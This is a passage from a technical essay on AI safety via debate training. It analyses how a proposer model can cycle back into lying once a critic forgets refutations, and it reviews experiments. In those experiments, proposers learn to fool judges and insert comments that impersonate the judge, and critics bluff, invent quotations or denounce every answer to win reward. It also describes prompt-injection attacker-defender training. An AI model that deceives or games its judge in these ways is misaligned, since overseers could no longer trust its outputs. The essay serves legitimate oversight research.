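Imhof and colleagues found that the time average of these cycles can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the population had settled on that strategy, even though it kept passing through defection.

Zero-sum games have a similar gap between average and current play. Many learning rules guarantee that play averaged over time approaches an equilibrium, and this holds for the players in the example with two halves of a proof, even though they cycle forever. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not apply to the population at any particular moment. In rock-paper-scissors, a training run that spends a third of its time on each option matches the equilibrium on average, but a checkpoint saved on any one day loses every game to an opponent that plays the option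 that beats it.

The same thing happens in the model of lying and skill. Between step 0 and the lie's return to 1%, the critic's skill averages exactly one half, the equilibrium value, because the log-odds of lying can return to their starting value only if $1 - 2q$ averages zero. The lie appears in about one debate in 2,000 over the same period. But at the checkpoint that ends this period, the critic's skill is about 0.27, and the lie is about to become six times as common.

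Balduzzi and colleagues found a related gap in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and try to win the most areas. The final agent from self-play did worse than the populations of agents produced by three other training methods. When the researchers instead evaluated all the agents that self-play had produced, the collection slightly outperformed two of those three populations. In their other test game, using the whole collection narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last.

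Developers could in principle deploy the average by picking a saved checkpoint at random for each question. (Averaging the checkpoints' weights would produce a different model, with no such guarantee.) They would have to pick again for each question, because a single checkpoint used for a whole run could come from a lying phase, which was the problem in the earlier sabotage example. Opponent pools apply a related idea during training.

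If developers deploy a single checkpoint, its safety depends on where in the cycle they saved it and on whether training continues. In the model's checkpoints from steps 59 and 146, the critic catches the lie half the time. With frozen weights, the step 59 checkpoint would tell the lie about once in four million debates, and the step 146 checkpoint would tell it more than 200,000 times as often. But the online training that Buhl and colleagues rely on would keep updating the weights, and at step 59 it would start to favor lying.

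## What has been measured in debate training

Developers can't tell where in a cycle a checkpoint sits unless they know how well its critic would refute false claims that the proposer no longer makes. The self-play win rate, which they usually track, doesn't measure this.

### What a steady win rate can hide

An honest proposer's win rate stays the same when the critic forgets a refutation, as the small game tree showed. Kenton and colleagues point out that a self-play win rate can also stay stable while both players keep changing their strategies. The players may be improving at the same pace, or both may be cycling through earlier strategies.

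Researchers who simulate evolution ran into this problem with competing populations, where each side's success depends on an opponent that is also evolving. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing current individuals against their opponents' ancestors, which do not change. Such tests are easy in debate training because developers can save a checkpoint at any time.

### Reading a cross-play table

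In cross-play, checkpoints from different points in training play against each other. In a cross-play table, each column is a proposer checkpoint, each row is a critic checkpoint, and each cell gives the proposer's win rate.

In the running example, suppose the early proposer uses the bad division half the time, and the middle and late proposers never do. As before, honest solutions win 60% of their debates, and the critic's skill against the bad division rises from 20% to 90% and then falls to 30%.

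| | Early proposer | Middle proposer | Late proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early critic | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Middle critic | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Late critic | 65% | 60% | 60% |

Self-play produces only the diagonal entries, where both players come from the same checkpoint. These fall from 70% to 60% by the middle checkpoint and are still 60% at the late one, although the critic has by then lost most of its skill at refuting this lie.

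Each column shows how successive critics do against one fixed proposer. If the critics kept improving, the numbers would fall steadily from the top of the column to the bottom. In the first column they fall from 70% to 35% and then rise to 65%, so the late critic has lost some of the skill that the middle critic had against that proposer.

Each row shows which proposer does best against one fixed critic. Against the middle critic, the honest proposers do 25 percentage points better than the early liar. Against the late critic, the early liar does 5 points better than the honest proposers, so lying is again the better strategy, even though no current proposer is lying.

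The bottom-left and top-right corners compare the checkpoints that are furthest apart in time. The bottom left matches the latest critic against the earliest proposer, and is the most likely place to find a forgotten refutation. The top right matches the latest proposer against the earliest critic. If the proposer does badly there, it may have forgotten how to answer objections that critics no longer raise.

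The four cells at the bottom right are all 60%, so someone who compared only the middle and late checkpoints would conclude that training had converged.

Cycling instead makes columns look alike even when their checkpoints are far apart in training. If the proposer plays rock at step 0 and again at step 300, those two checkpoints get the same results against every critic.

Yu and colleagues published a broader table for attackers and defenders in safety training, where a defender that replayed old attacks kept its resistance to earlier attackers. For debate, even a full table can hide that critics have forgotten how to refute a particular lie. Suppose an early proposer makes honest mistakes in 40% of its debates and tells that lie in 5%. If later critics catch 80% of the mistakes instead of 50%, the proposer's win rate falls by 12 points. If they also refute the lie only 30% of the time instead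 of 90%, its win rate rises by 3 points. The table shows only the net fall of 9 points, which looks as if the critics have simply improved.

Rare lies are also hard to detect in whole-game results. If a proposer tells the lie in 1% of its debates, the same loss of skill raises its win rate by only 0.6 points. Each cell would need more than 50,000 debates for that difference to reach two standard errors.

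### From attacks that worked to lies that failed

Yu and colleagues also define a number for forgetting. Let $H_{t_0}$ be the set of attacks by the attacker at step $t_0$ that succeeded against the defender at that step, and let $A_t(x)$ be the probability that attack $x$ succeeds against the defender at step $t$. The forgetting statistic is the average rise in success:

$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in H_{t_0}}\left[A_t(x) - A_{t_0}(x)\right].$$

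Yu and colleagues count the defender as having forgotten if $F$ exceeds a chosen positive tolerance. In debate, an attack is a false proof, and it succeeds if the judge accepts it.

This is a reasonable check on whether a defender has become worse than it was when the attacks worked, but it is less suited to a skill that rises and then falls. In the running example, the bad division beats the early critic 80% of the time, the middle critic 10% and the late critic 70%. Measured from the early checkpoint, $F$ is −0.7 at the middle one and −0.1 at the late one. The late value is still negative, which counts as no forgetting, although the critic has lost most of what it learned. Plotting $F$ over time would show the rise from −0.7 to −0.1.

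Starting from the middle checkpoint doesn't help much. By then the proposer rarely tells the lie and the critic usually catches it, so there may be no successful examples to put in the set.

It is more direct to collect the lies that failed. Developers can save false proofs that an earlier critic reliably refuted and give them to later critics, with the same judge and the same limit on length. For a bank $B$ of such proofs, the average loss of refutation skill between steps $s$ and $t$ is

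$$G(s, t) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\left[q_s(x) - q_t(x)\right],$$

where $q_t(x)$ is the probability that the critic at step $t$ gets proof $x$ rejected. Between the middle and late checkpoints in the example, $G$ is 0.6. Twenty debates per critic on the bad division would be enough to put that difference nearly five standard errors from zero. The bank works even when the current proposer never lies, because the old proofs supply the lies.

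Developers have to guard against one statistical trap. A critic that refutes some false proof half of the time may refute it once by luck and so get it into the bank. A later critic with exactly the same skill would then seem to have dropped from 100% to 50%. The remedy is to run the old critic on the bank again and compare the later critic with those fresh results. (The forgetting statistic has the opposite problem. If one successful attempt serves both to select an attack and to estimate its earlier success rate, that rate is always 100%, and $F$ can never be positive.)

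### The Google DeepMind experiment

None of the main debate-training experiments so far shows the full cycle from honesty back to lying. Kenton and colleagues came closest to looking for it in a mathematics experiment published in August 2026. Its problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The weaker, frozen judge can solve about two thirds of them on its own, and the model that plays both debaters soon overtakes it.

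On held-out problems, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A model rewarded for matching the known answers reached 77.3%. The results after the peak are more relevant to cycling. Without a critic, the proposer was learning to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer.

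Accuracy and the quality of the verdicts stayed steady, which is evidence against a large relapse into lying, since that would probably have lowered both. Smaller relapses are harder to rule out because the main curves pool four debate runs and average each point over neighbouring steps, so swings at different times in different runs would partly cancel out. Kenton and colleagues did, however, check that the individual runs had similar dynamics. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep two-player training stable. In the earlier model of lying and refutation skill, slowing every process to a quarter of its speed makes each swing take four times as many steps, so a run of the same length contains fewer swings.

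The researchers ran the cross-play test on a debate run that limited critiques to 100 words. They matched each checkpoint with opponents from the same point in training and from points 5% of the run earlier and later. Against a fixed critic, later proposers did better until about 40% of the way through training. Against a fixed proposer, later critics did better until about 25% of the way through. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

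This is decent evidence against rapid cycling, in which strategies change a lot within 5% of the run, but a slow loss of skill could easily go undetected. Suppose the critic's win rate against one lie fell steadily from 90% at the 40% mark to 30% at the end of training. Checkpoints 5% apart would differ by 5 points on that lie. If the proposer told that lie in 1% of its debates, the checkpoints' overall win rates would differ by 0.05 points, too little to see on a heatmap. A match between the final critic and a proposer from the start of training would be far more informative, but it is well outside the band that Kenton and colleagues tested.

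The experiment also never reached the point where the cycle is supposed to begin, when the critic has no errors left to train on. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong at the peak.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solution was right. Later it rarely did, even though its instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It had learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem allowed complex numbers, but this seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

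In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing the proposer of misreading the question. Nearly all of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes. A critic rewarded for this gets little practice at exposing bad divisions, even if the proposer keeps making them.

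The runs without a critic could supply a good set of false solutions for testing critics. Proposers in those runs learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all solutions by 60%. The proposers also declared some problems flawed. Proposers trained with a critic still did this occasionally, but they did not develop the same habit of impersonation. Developers could show the false solutions to critics from every stage of a debate run and measure whether the ability to expose them rose, held steady or fell.

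### How much trained skill there is to lose

Forgetting matters only if training made the critic better at protecting the judge than an untrained critic. The evidence conflicts on whether training has this effect.

In the best-of-*n* experiments mentioned earlier, Arcadia Alignment tested how much an optimised critic adds. In the main tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters on 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. They compared a critic that gave an arbitrary critique with one that gave the most damaging of ten. Adding a critic improved accuracy on programming and formal proofs, but optimising the critic made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of task.

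The researchers consider this unsettled. Their method could not detect small gains, and they suspect a better critic might help once the proposer is under stronger pressure to fool the judge. The experiment did not update any weights, so neither side could forget anything.

Kenton and colleagues report the opposite from preliminary runs with real training. Critics that stayed frozen while the proposer trained did no better than having no critic at all, and they conclude that the two have to train together. The results may differ because picking the best of 20 solutions only finds lies that the model already tells fairly often, whereas thousands of training updates can lead it to lies that a fixed critic can't counter. If so, the critic's trained skill matters most late in training, when the proposer may also have stopped giving the critic practice at it.

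Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic by itself, on solutions from a frozen proposer, with access to the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest the judge may be too noisy or too hard to sway.

If the critic relearns to persuade the judge as slowly as it first learned, a returning lie would have a long time to spread. Relearning may well be faster, but the experiment trained the critic only once, so it did not measure relearning speed. The task was also broader than refutation, because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

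### A critic that attacks everything

In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model shifted from sound refutation to a tactic that won more debates. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition math problems, mostly with a much smaller Llama model as judge. In one version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last.

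After about 50 steps of this version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to denounce every proposal in strong language, whether or not it contained an error. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer but moved in the same direction. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising. These results come from a single random seed.

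This change resembles the conflicting updates described earlier, in which training strengthens one kind of criticism at the expense of another. The critic's blanket denunciation persuaded the judge. Disuse does not explain the change, since some proposals were still wrong and the critic could still have earned reward by exposing them. The transcripts don't show whether the critic could still have produced a sound refutation if asked.

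Denouncing everything also weakens the incentive to be honest, which testing the critic only on a bank of lies would not reveal. The reward gap $D = q - (1 - h)$ is the rate at which the judge rejects lies minus the rate at which it rejects honest proofs. Suppose those rates start at 80% and 20%, so that $D = 0.6$. After the critic learns to denounce everything, they might be 95% and 85%, which gives $D = 0.1$. The critic's score on the bank has risen, but the penalty for lying has fallen by five sixths. Developers should therefore test critics on correct proofs as well as false ones. In the actual runs, some of the gap presumably survived, because the proposer continued to get more answers right.

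Kenton and colleagues ran into a version of the same problem. In early runs without a word limit, their critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. They think that, without some such restriction, a critic will learn to exploit the judge by default. They also acknowledge that a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

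The two experiments differed in how well the model could do its task before training. Kenton and colleagues note that the model used by Wells and colleagues had already largely mastered its problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. A nearly mastered task suits a test for forgetting, because the model makes few honest mistakes for the critic to practice on. But a critic that wins by objecting to everything makes the results hard to interpret, and a run of about 100 steps leaves little time for a lie to disappear and return.

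### Older experiments with assigned roles

Arnesen and colleagues assigned their debaters opposite answers, so false answers never left training. Their way of measuring skill is still useful because they compared checkpoints with one another instead of relying on self-play. Every checkpoint debated every other one. Each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend. They used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

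By these ratings, the model before self-play training would have won 31% of its debates against the average checkpoint, and the fully trained model would have won 67%. The fully trained model beat the starting one 82.5% of the time. The judge, which could not read the stories under debate, became about 4 percentage points more accurate.

However, Elo ratings are poor at detecting cycles because they give each player a single number, which describes only the transitive part of a game. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating. A table of head-to-head results would be more informative.

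The training method also gave little opportunity for forgetting. Arnesen and colleagues trained in two rounds. In the second, they retrained the starting model on a shuffled mixture of debates from both rounds, so the final model was never trained on newer debates alone. All the checkpoints in the main comparison came from the second round.

The debaters may not have had much refutation skill to lose. The judge was right 77% of the time when it read a debate and 75% when it read two sets of speeches whose writers had never seen each other's arguments. Its verdicts were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that explicit refutation had little effect on the judge. If so, its verdicts can't show whether the debaters lost that skill.

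In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that would fool a small verifier model. They trained the verifier to predict whether solutions were correct, and it became more robust to adversarial solutions over successive rounds. This fits the idea that regular practice against lies maintains the skill of catching them, although there was no period without lies for comparison. People checking solutions under time pressure became less accurate on the sneaky provers' work as training went on, so those provers were evidently getting better at deception.

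Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate, but the prover barely changed from its starting point and behaved much like a model that was not learning. The experiment therefore could not test for forgetting or cycling, because a prover that barely changes cannot abandon a lie or return to it.

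## Training against past opponents

An opponent pool is a store of past checkpoints that lets the critic keep training against lies the current proposer no longer tells. In some debates, a stored proposer argues against the current critic, or a stored critic argues against the current proposer. The stored model's weights stay fixed, so only the current model learns from the result.

### Answering the opponent's average

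An early version of this idea is fictitious play, in which each player counts how often the opponent has used each option so far, then picks whatever would have done best against those totals. In 1951, George Brown published the procedure and Julia Robinson proved that it converges in two-player zero-sum games, as *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) recounts.

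Suppose that both players in rock-paper-scissors open with rock and, when two options tie, stay with the one they are using. They will then always make the same choice. After round 1 the record holds one rock, so both switch to paper. After round 3 it holds one rock and two papers. Paper would have scored +1 against that record (one win, two draws), and so would scissors (two wins, one loss), so both players stay with paper. After round 4 the record holds a third paper, and both switch to scissors, which would now have scored +2 to paper's +1.

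| Rounds | Both players choose | Record afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) | Best reply to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | Scissors |
| 5–10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | Rock |
| 11–19 | Rock | 10, 3, 6 | Paper |
| 20–31 | Paper | 10, 15, 6 | Scissors |

The players never settle on one option, and each run of the same option lasts three rounds longer than the one before. Even so, the options' shares of total play even out. After 976 rounds, the most common option accounts for 36% of play and the least common for 31%. The best reply to those shares earns only 0.027 points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. So average play converges to the equilibrium while current play keeps cycling. The same gap between average and current play made the last checkpoint unsafe in the earlier examples.

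Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the remaining gain shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that other researchers have verified this for a family of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors. But Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten options per player in which the gain shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. A debater can say far more than ten things, so the theorem by itself gives no reason to expect convergence within a realistic training run.

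Suppose debaters in the three-strategy debate model train by fictitious play, keeping the refutation lowers a debater's payoff by 0.02 per debate, and the record starts with 100 debates in which everyone lies. Being honest and keeping the refutation is the best reply until lies fall to 1% of the record, after 10,000 debates. Dropping the refutation then gives a slightly higher payoff. Lying becomes the best reply only at about 19,800 debates, when debaters without the refutation are nearly as common in the record as debaters with it, and the new lying phase lasts for only about 200 debates.

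Fictitious play therefore doesn't end the cycle when the refutation has a drawback, but it limits lying to a small share of play. The calculation assumes that players respond perfectly to the record of past play, even when lies are very rare in it. A neural network may not, because very rare events have little effect on a learner, as the ultimatum game illustrated.

### Choosing which past opponent to play

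A network can approximate the best reply to its past opponents by playing against opponents drawn at random from among them, because over many games it faces their average. This is the idea behind fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and colleagues developed for games with sequences of moves. In the version that uses saved checkpoints, each checkpoint is equally likely to be the next opponent.

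Equal chances waste games on opponents that the current player already beats easily. Prioritised sampling picks harder opponents more often. If $v_i$ is the current player's win rate against checkpoint $i$, the probability of drawing that checkpoint is

$$P(i) = \frac{(1 - v_i)^k}{\sum_j (1 - v_j)^k}.$$

The exponent $k$ sets how strongly the sampling favours hard opponents, and $k = 0$ brings back equal chances. For a pool of four checkpoints:

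| Win rate against the checkpoint | $k = 0$ | $k = 1/2$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25.0% | 10.1% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 25.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 31.9% | 34.5% | 31.9% |
| 30% | 25.0% | 37.8% | 48.3% | 62.6% |

The developers have to keep measuring the win rates, since a checkpoint that was easy to beat last week may now be hard. If the current player forgets how to beat an old opponent, its win rate against that opponent falls, and the method is designed to then pair the two more often.

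A high $k$ can hurt training when an opponent is currently unbeatable, because methods such as GRPO get no signal when every attempt fails. Weighting by $v_i(1 - v_i)$ avoids this by favouring even matches. In the example, this weighting gives the most games (37.5%) to the checkpoint that the player beats half the time.

### Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft

The best-known game programs differed widely in how much they used pools of past versions. The first AlphaGo, in 2016, improved its move-choosing network by playing it against randomly chosen earlier versions, so that it would not adapt too narrowly to its current self. A year later, AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best version so far, and AlphaZero used the latest one.

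This doesn't show that pools are unnecessary, because AlphaGo's network played its pool games without looking ahead, whereas both successors searched many possible continuations before each move in training. Search can find a refutation again even if the network now assigns it a low probability. A debate critic has no comparable procedure unless its own reasoning serves as one.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, played about 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones. Each past version had a score that fell when the current version beat it, and the current version played higher-scoring versions more often.

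AlphaStar took training against past opponents furthest. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's 2019 paper on the program, describes a league of continually adapting strategies and counter-strategies, and reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Its main agents played 35% of their games against the current version, 50% against past members of the league, chosen by prioritised sampling, and 15% against "forgotten" players and past exploiters. Forgotten players were past versions that the agent could no longer beat, and exploiters were agents that DeepMind trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

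DeepMind also compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified set-up, measuring each agent's rating and its worst win rate against any of its own past versions. Plain self-play earned almost as high a rating as an even mixture of self-play and prioritised sampling, but its worst win rate was much lower. Choosing opponents only from past versions, all equally likely, protected against forgetting but led to a far lower rating. Either measure alone could therefore have misled a developer about which opponents to use.

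### Mixed results from smaller games

Experiments in 2026 have not shown a consistent advantage for pools of past opponents. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) used a simplified fighting game whose moves counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. Their pool-trained agents played 80% of games against the current version and 20% against up to 16 past snapshots, with prioritised sampling at $k = 1/2$. They trained five agents with each method.

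The pool-trained agents outperformed agents trained by every other method in head-to-head play. As a more demanding test, the researchers then froze each final agent and trained new opponents specifically to beat it. Against these opponents, the pool-trained agents showed no significant advantage over agents trained by plain self-play, so there was no clear evidence that they were harder to exploit. McDonald and colleagues caution that they tuned all the methods only roughly and that a stronger opponent might find weaknesses theirs missed.

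Training against a pool of past opponents did worse than plain self-play in Big 2, a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of their cards. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) compared the two methods using two learning algorithms and tested the trained agents against three fixed, rule-based opponents.

| Learning algorithm | Training opponents | Random | Greedy | Smart |
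|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (a policy-gradient method) | Current version | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| | Checkpoint pool | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Monte Carlo Q (learns the value of each move) | Current version | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| | Checkpoint pool | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |

Patwa thinks the pool used part of a limited training budget on mistakes the agent had already learned to beat, and suggests it might do better in longer training. All six comparisons agree in direction, but each result comes from a single training run, and with 1,000 test games the gap between 64.8% and 61.6% is only about one and a half standard errors.

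Another possible explanation is that each game against stored checkpoints yielded fewer training examples. In current-version self-play, one model controlled all four seats and learned from every seat, whereas the stored checkpoints' moves were not used for training. The same would happen in debate, where one self-play debate trains both the proposer and the critic, but a debate against a frozen opponent trains only one of them. The tests also included no past versions of the agent, so they couldn't have detected the benefit that a pool is supposed to provide.

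*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a simulated badminton game. Agents first trained for three million steps against recent checkpoints. Some then continued this way, while others switched to a broader mixture in which 70% of opponents came from across the training history, with later ones more likely. Over five runs, the agents that kept playing recent opponents levelled off at around three million steps, while the others kept improving until five or six million. Both groups trained against some past versions, so the experiment tests how far back an opponent pool should reach, not whether to have one.

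The result least favorable to opponent pools comes from wind power. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for two simulated turbines against an adversary that falsified its sensor readings. In one method, each new controller trained only against the newest adversary, and in another it trained against all earlier adversaries, each equally likely to be chosen. In the final comparison, the best controller trained only on the newest adversaries produced, in its worst case, about 8% more power than a simple baseline. The other controllers' worst cases were losses of 32% and 39%.

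That training method did cause forgetting. The sixth controller in the sequence could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise, and the ninth did badly when the sensors were accurate. But the researchers compared the best controller from each sequence, so forgetting in the others did not affect the comparison. Developers who save every checkpoint can also choose the best one, provided that their tests include whatever the later checkpoints have forgotten. Tests of a debate critic would therefore need to include the lies it faced earlier in training.

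### Language models trained against earlier attackers

The closest work with language models is in security. A prompt injection attack hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write such instructions and another to carry out tasks on web pages without leaking the user's private information. They worried about the same cycle of forgetting and relearning as in debate training.

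In their setup, only the agent trains against past opponents. In each episode, it faces an attacker drawn uniformly from all the attacker checkpoints so far. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses and does not earn reward for tricks that work only on outdated agents.

With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, the pool reduced the average success rate of attacks from 15% to 12%. The figures for each attacker, averaged over three runs, are more informative:

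| Attacker | Agent trained without the pool | Agent trained with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3% | 3% |
| Rival self-play method | 6% | 6% |
| Attacker from training without the pool | 10% | 6% |
| Attacker from training with the pool | 41% | 34% |

The pool made no difference against the two weakest attackers. Most of the benefit was against the strongest one, where the pool-trained agent had an advantage because it had practised against that attacker's earlier versions. This looks more like the benefit of varied practice than evidence that the pool prevented forgetting.

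Wang and colleagues also published a cross-play table for the pool-trained Gemma agent, which shows no sign of forgetting. The round-5 attacker succeeded 24% of the time against the round-5 agent and 19% against the agents from rounds 10 and 15. There is no matching table for the agent trained without the pool, so we don't know whether that agent forgot anything. With a different base model, Qwen 3 14B, the final attacker's success rate rose from 10% against the round-10 agent to 17% against the round-15 agent, so a pool evidently doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

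Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, gave both sides past opponents. Their measure was the share of tasks that the agent completed without obeying an injected instruction. In one training run for each version, with 1,187 test cases, the results were:

| Who trains against past opponents | Safe task completion |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 51.73% |
| Defender only | 52.15% |
| Attacker only | 52.65% |
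| Both sides | 54.09% |

Using past opponents on both sides gained 28 cases, and using them only for the defender gained about five. These differences are small enough that a second training run could change the order. Later fine-tuning on demonstrations of safe behaviour under attack had a much larger effect, raising the agent's average safe completion over three evaluations from 54.84% to 76.24%. The pool of past opponents contributed to that stage too, because stored attackers generated the attacks in the demonstrations. When the researchers replaced those with fixed attacks and changed nothing else, safe completion was about 10 points lower.

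### A game-solving method tried on debate

None of these experiments trained debaters. However, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses debate as its example for follow-the-perturbed-leader, a method closely related to fictitious play. In each round, the player adds up the opponent's past moves, adds random noise, and plays the best reply to the result. The noise stops small changes in the totals from causing abrupt, predictable switches in strategy.

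The attraction for debate is how the method copes with a huge number of options. A player's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best single option throughout. If there are $N$ options and $T$ rounds, total regret grows no faster than about

$$\sqrt{T \ln N}.$$

When both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium. The number of possible statements, $N$, grows exponentially with statement length, but $\ln N$ grows only linearly. For 1,000-bit statements, $\ln N$ is about 693, so reducing average regret to 0.1 takes about 69,000 rounds, up to a constant factor.

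The result assumes that each round is a single call to an oracle that returns the best reply to the opponent's whole history. For a language model, finding even a rough best reply could take an entire training run, and 69,000 training runs would be infeasible. The guarantee also applies to average play, so it doesn't solve the problem of the last checkpoint.

The accompanying debate experiment involved no training. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with one debater assigned the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. After each round, the judge reported a probability for each answer. The researchers added noise to the probabilities shown to the debaters, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. When they did both, the judge chose the right answer more often than in the unmodified debates ($p = 0.045$, one-sided test).

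That is weak evidence, since the researchers tried three variants and a standard correction would require a $p$-value below about 0.017. A more important problem is that the debaters responded to feedback from earlier rounds of the same debate and had no record of past strategies, so the experiment tested the method's noise but not its memory.

### How well a pool fits debate

In StarCraft, the current version of an agent can learn something from playing almost any past version. Debate training produces a more uneven pool of past opponents, with a few early proposers that lie, often crudely, followed by a long series of honest ones. Sampling uniformly from this pool mostly produces additional debates with honest proposers.

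The two-equation model of lying and refutation skill can show how much this matters. Suppose the developers add one pool debate for every five ordinary ones, and that 5 of the 100 stored proposers use the bad division half of the time. The pool then supplies the lie at a rate of $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$ of the number of ordinary debates. The critic's equation becomes

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = b\,(p + \varepsilon)(1 - q) - d\,q,$$

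and the rest point moves from $p = d/b$ to

$$p = \frac{d}{b} - \varepsilon.$$

Each lie supplied by the pool replaces one that the current proposer would otherwise have to tell for the critic to keep its skill. With the earlier constants, the long-run frequency of lying falls from 1% to 0.5%. If the pool supplied lies at a rate above 1%, the critic's skill would settle above the threshold even if the current proposer never lied, and the cycle would stop. But if the pool grows to 1,000 checkpoints and still only five of them lie, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.05% and most of the benefit disappears.

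Prioritised sampling in its standard form doesn't work well here. It favours opponents the critic often loses to, but a critic is supposed to lose to honest proposers, so a low win rate against one is no sign of forgetting. In the cross-play example, the critic at its best won 65% of its debates against the early, lying proposer and 40% against honest ones. In a pool of one such liar and 99 honest proposers, with $k = 1$, the liar would get 0.6% of the pool debates, less than its equal share of 1%. After the critic's skill had faded and its win rate against the liar had dropped to 35%, the liar's share would rise only to 1.1%.

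A better rule, suggested by AlphaStar's separate allowance for forgotten players, is to favour opponents against which the critic now does worse than it once did. In the example, the critic's win rate has fallen by 30 points against the liar and not at all against the honest proposers. The rule works if the stored proposer lies often. If it tells the lie in only 1% of its debates, the drop is less than a percentage point and would be too small to distinguish from noise.

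There is a second use for a pool that gets less attention, which is to make the proposer face old critics. In the running example, the faded critic misses the bad division 70% of the time, so lying beats honesty's 60%. Suppose, however, that a fifth of the proposer's debates are against stored critics from the period when they caught it 90% of the time. The lie then wins

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 58\%$$

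of its debates, slightly less than honesty. The current critic is no better than before, but the proposer has no incentive to start lying. If what the developers plan to deploy is the proposer alone, that may be enough.

This arrangement works only by a small margin. If only a tenth of the debates were against stored critics, the lie would win 64% of the time. A pool with many critics from early in training has the same problem, because those critics had not yet learned the refutation. The arrangement also helps only against lies that some stored critic can refute.

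The quality of the old lies also limits this method. If an early proposer's lie is so clumsy that the judge would reject it without help, the critic wins whatever it writes and gets no useful practice. The critic might also learn to recognise early checkpoints by their style, such as shorter solutions or untidy notation, and attack them without finding the error. It would then do well against the pool but miss the same bad division in a polished proof. Old proposers can at least respond to the critic where the rules allow a rebuttal. In debates without one, a stored proof would work as well as a stored proposer and take less compute.

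Finally, a pool contains only lies that some earlier proposer has told. In the fighting-game experiment, one special attack requires holding a button for 15 consecutive decisions and then releasing it in a particular way, which random play manages about 0.001% of the time. Agents trained by one form of plain self-play learned the move briefly and then lost it. The pool-trained agents hardly ever used it, so their stored snapshots gave almost no practice against it. Similarly, if no past proposer has invented a quotation from a textbook, training against the pool won't prepare the critic for the first one it faces.

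## Replaying old lies and requiring new ones

Developers can save an old proposer's false proofs and put them back into training, so a debate critic can practise against them without the proposer. This is called replay. An opponent pool instead stores the whole model, which may not lie the next time it plays.

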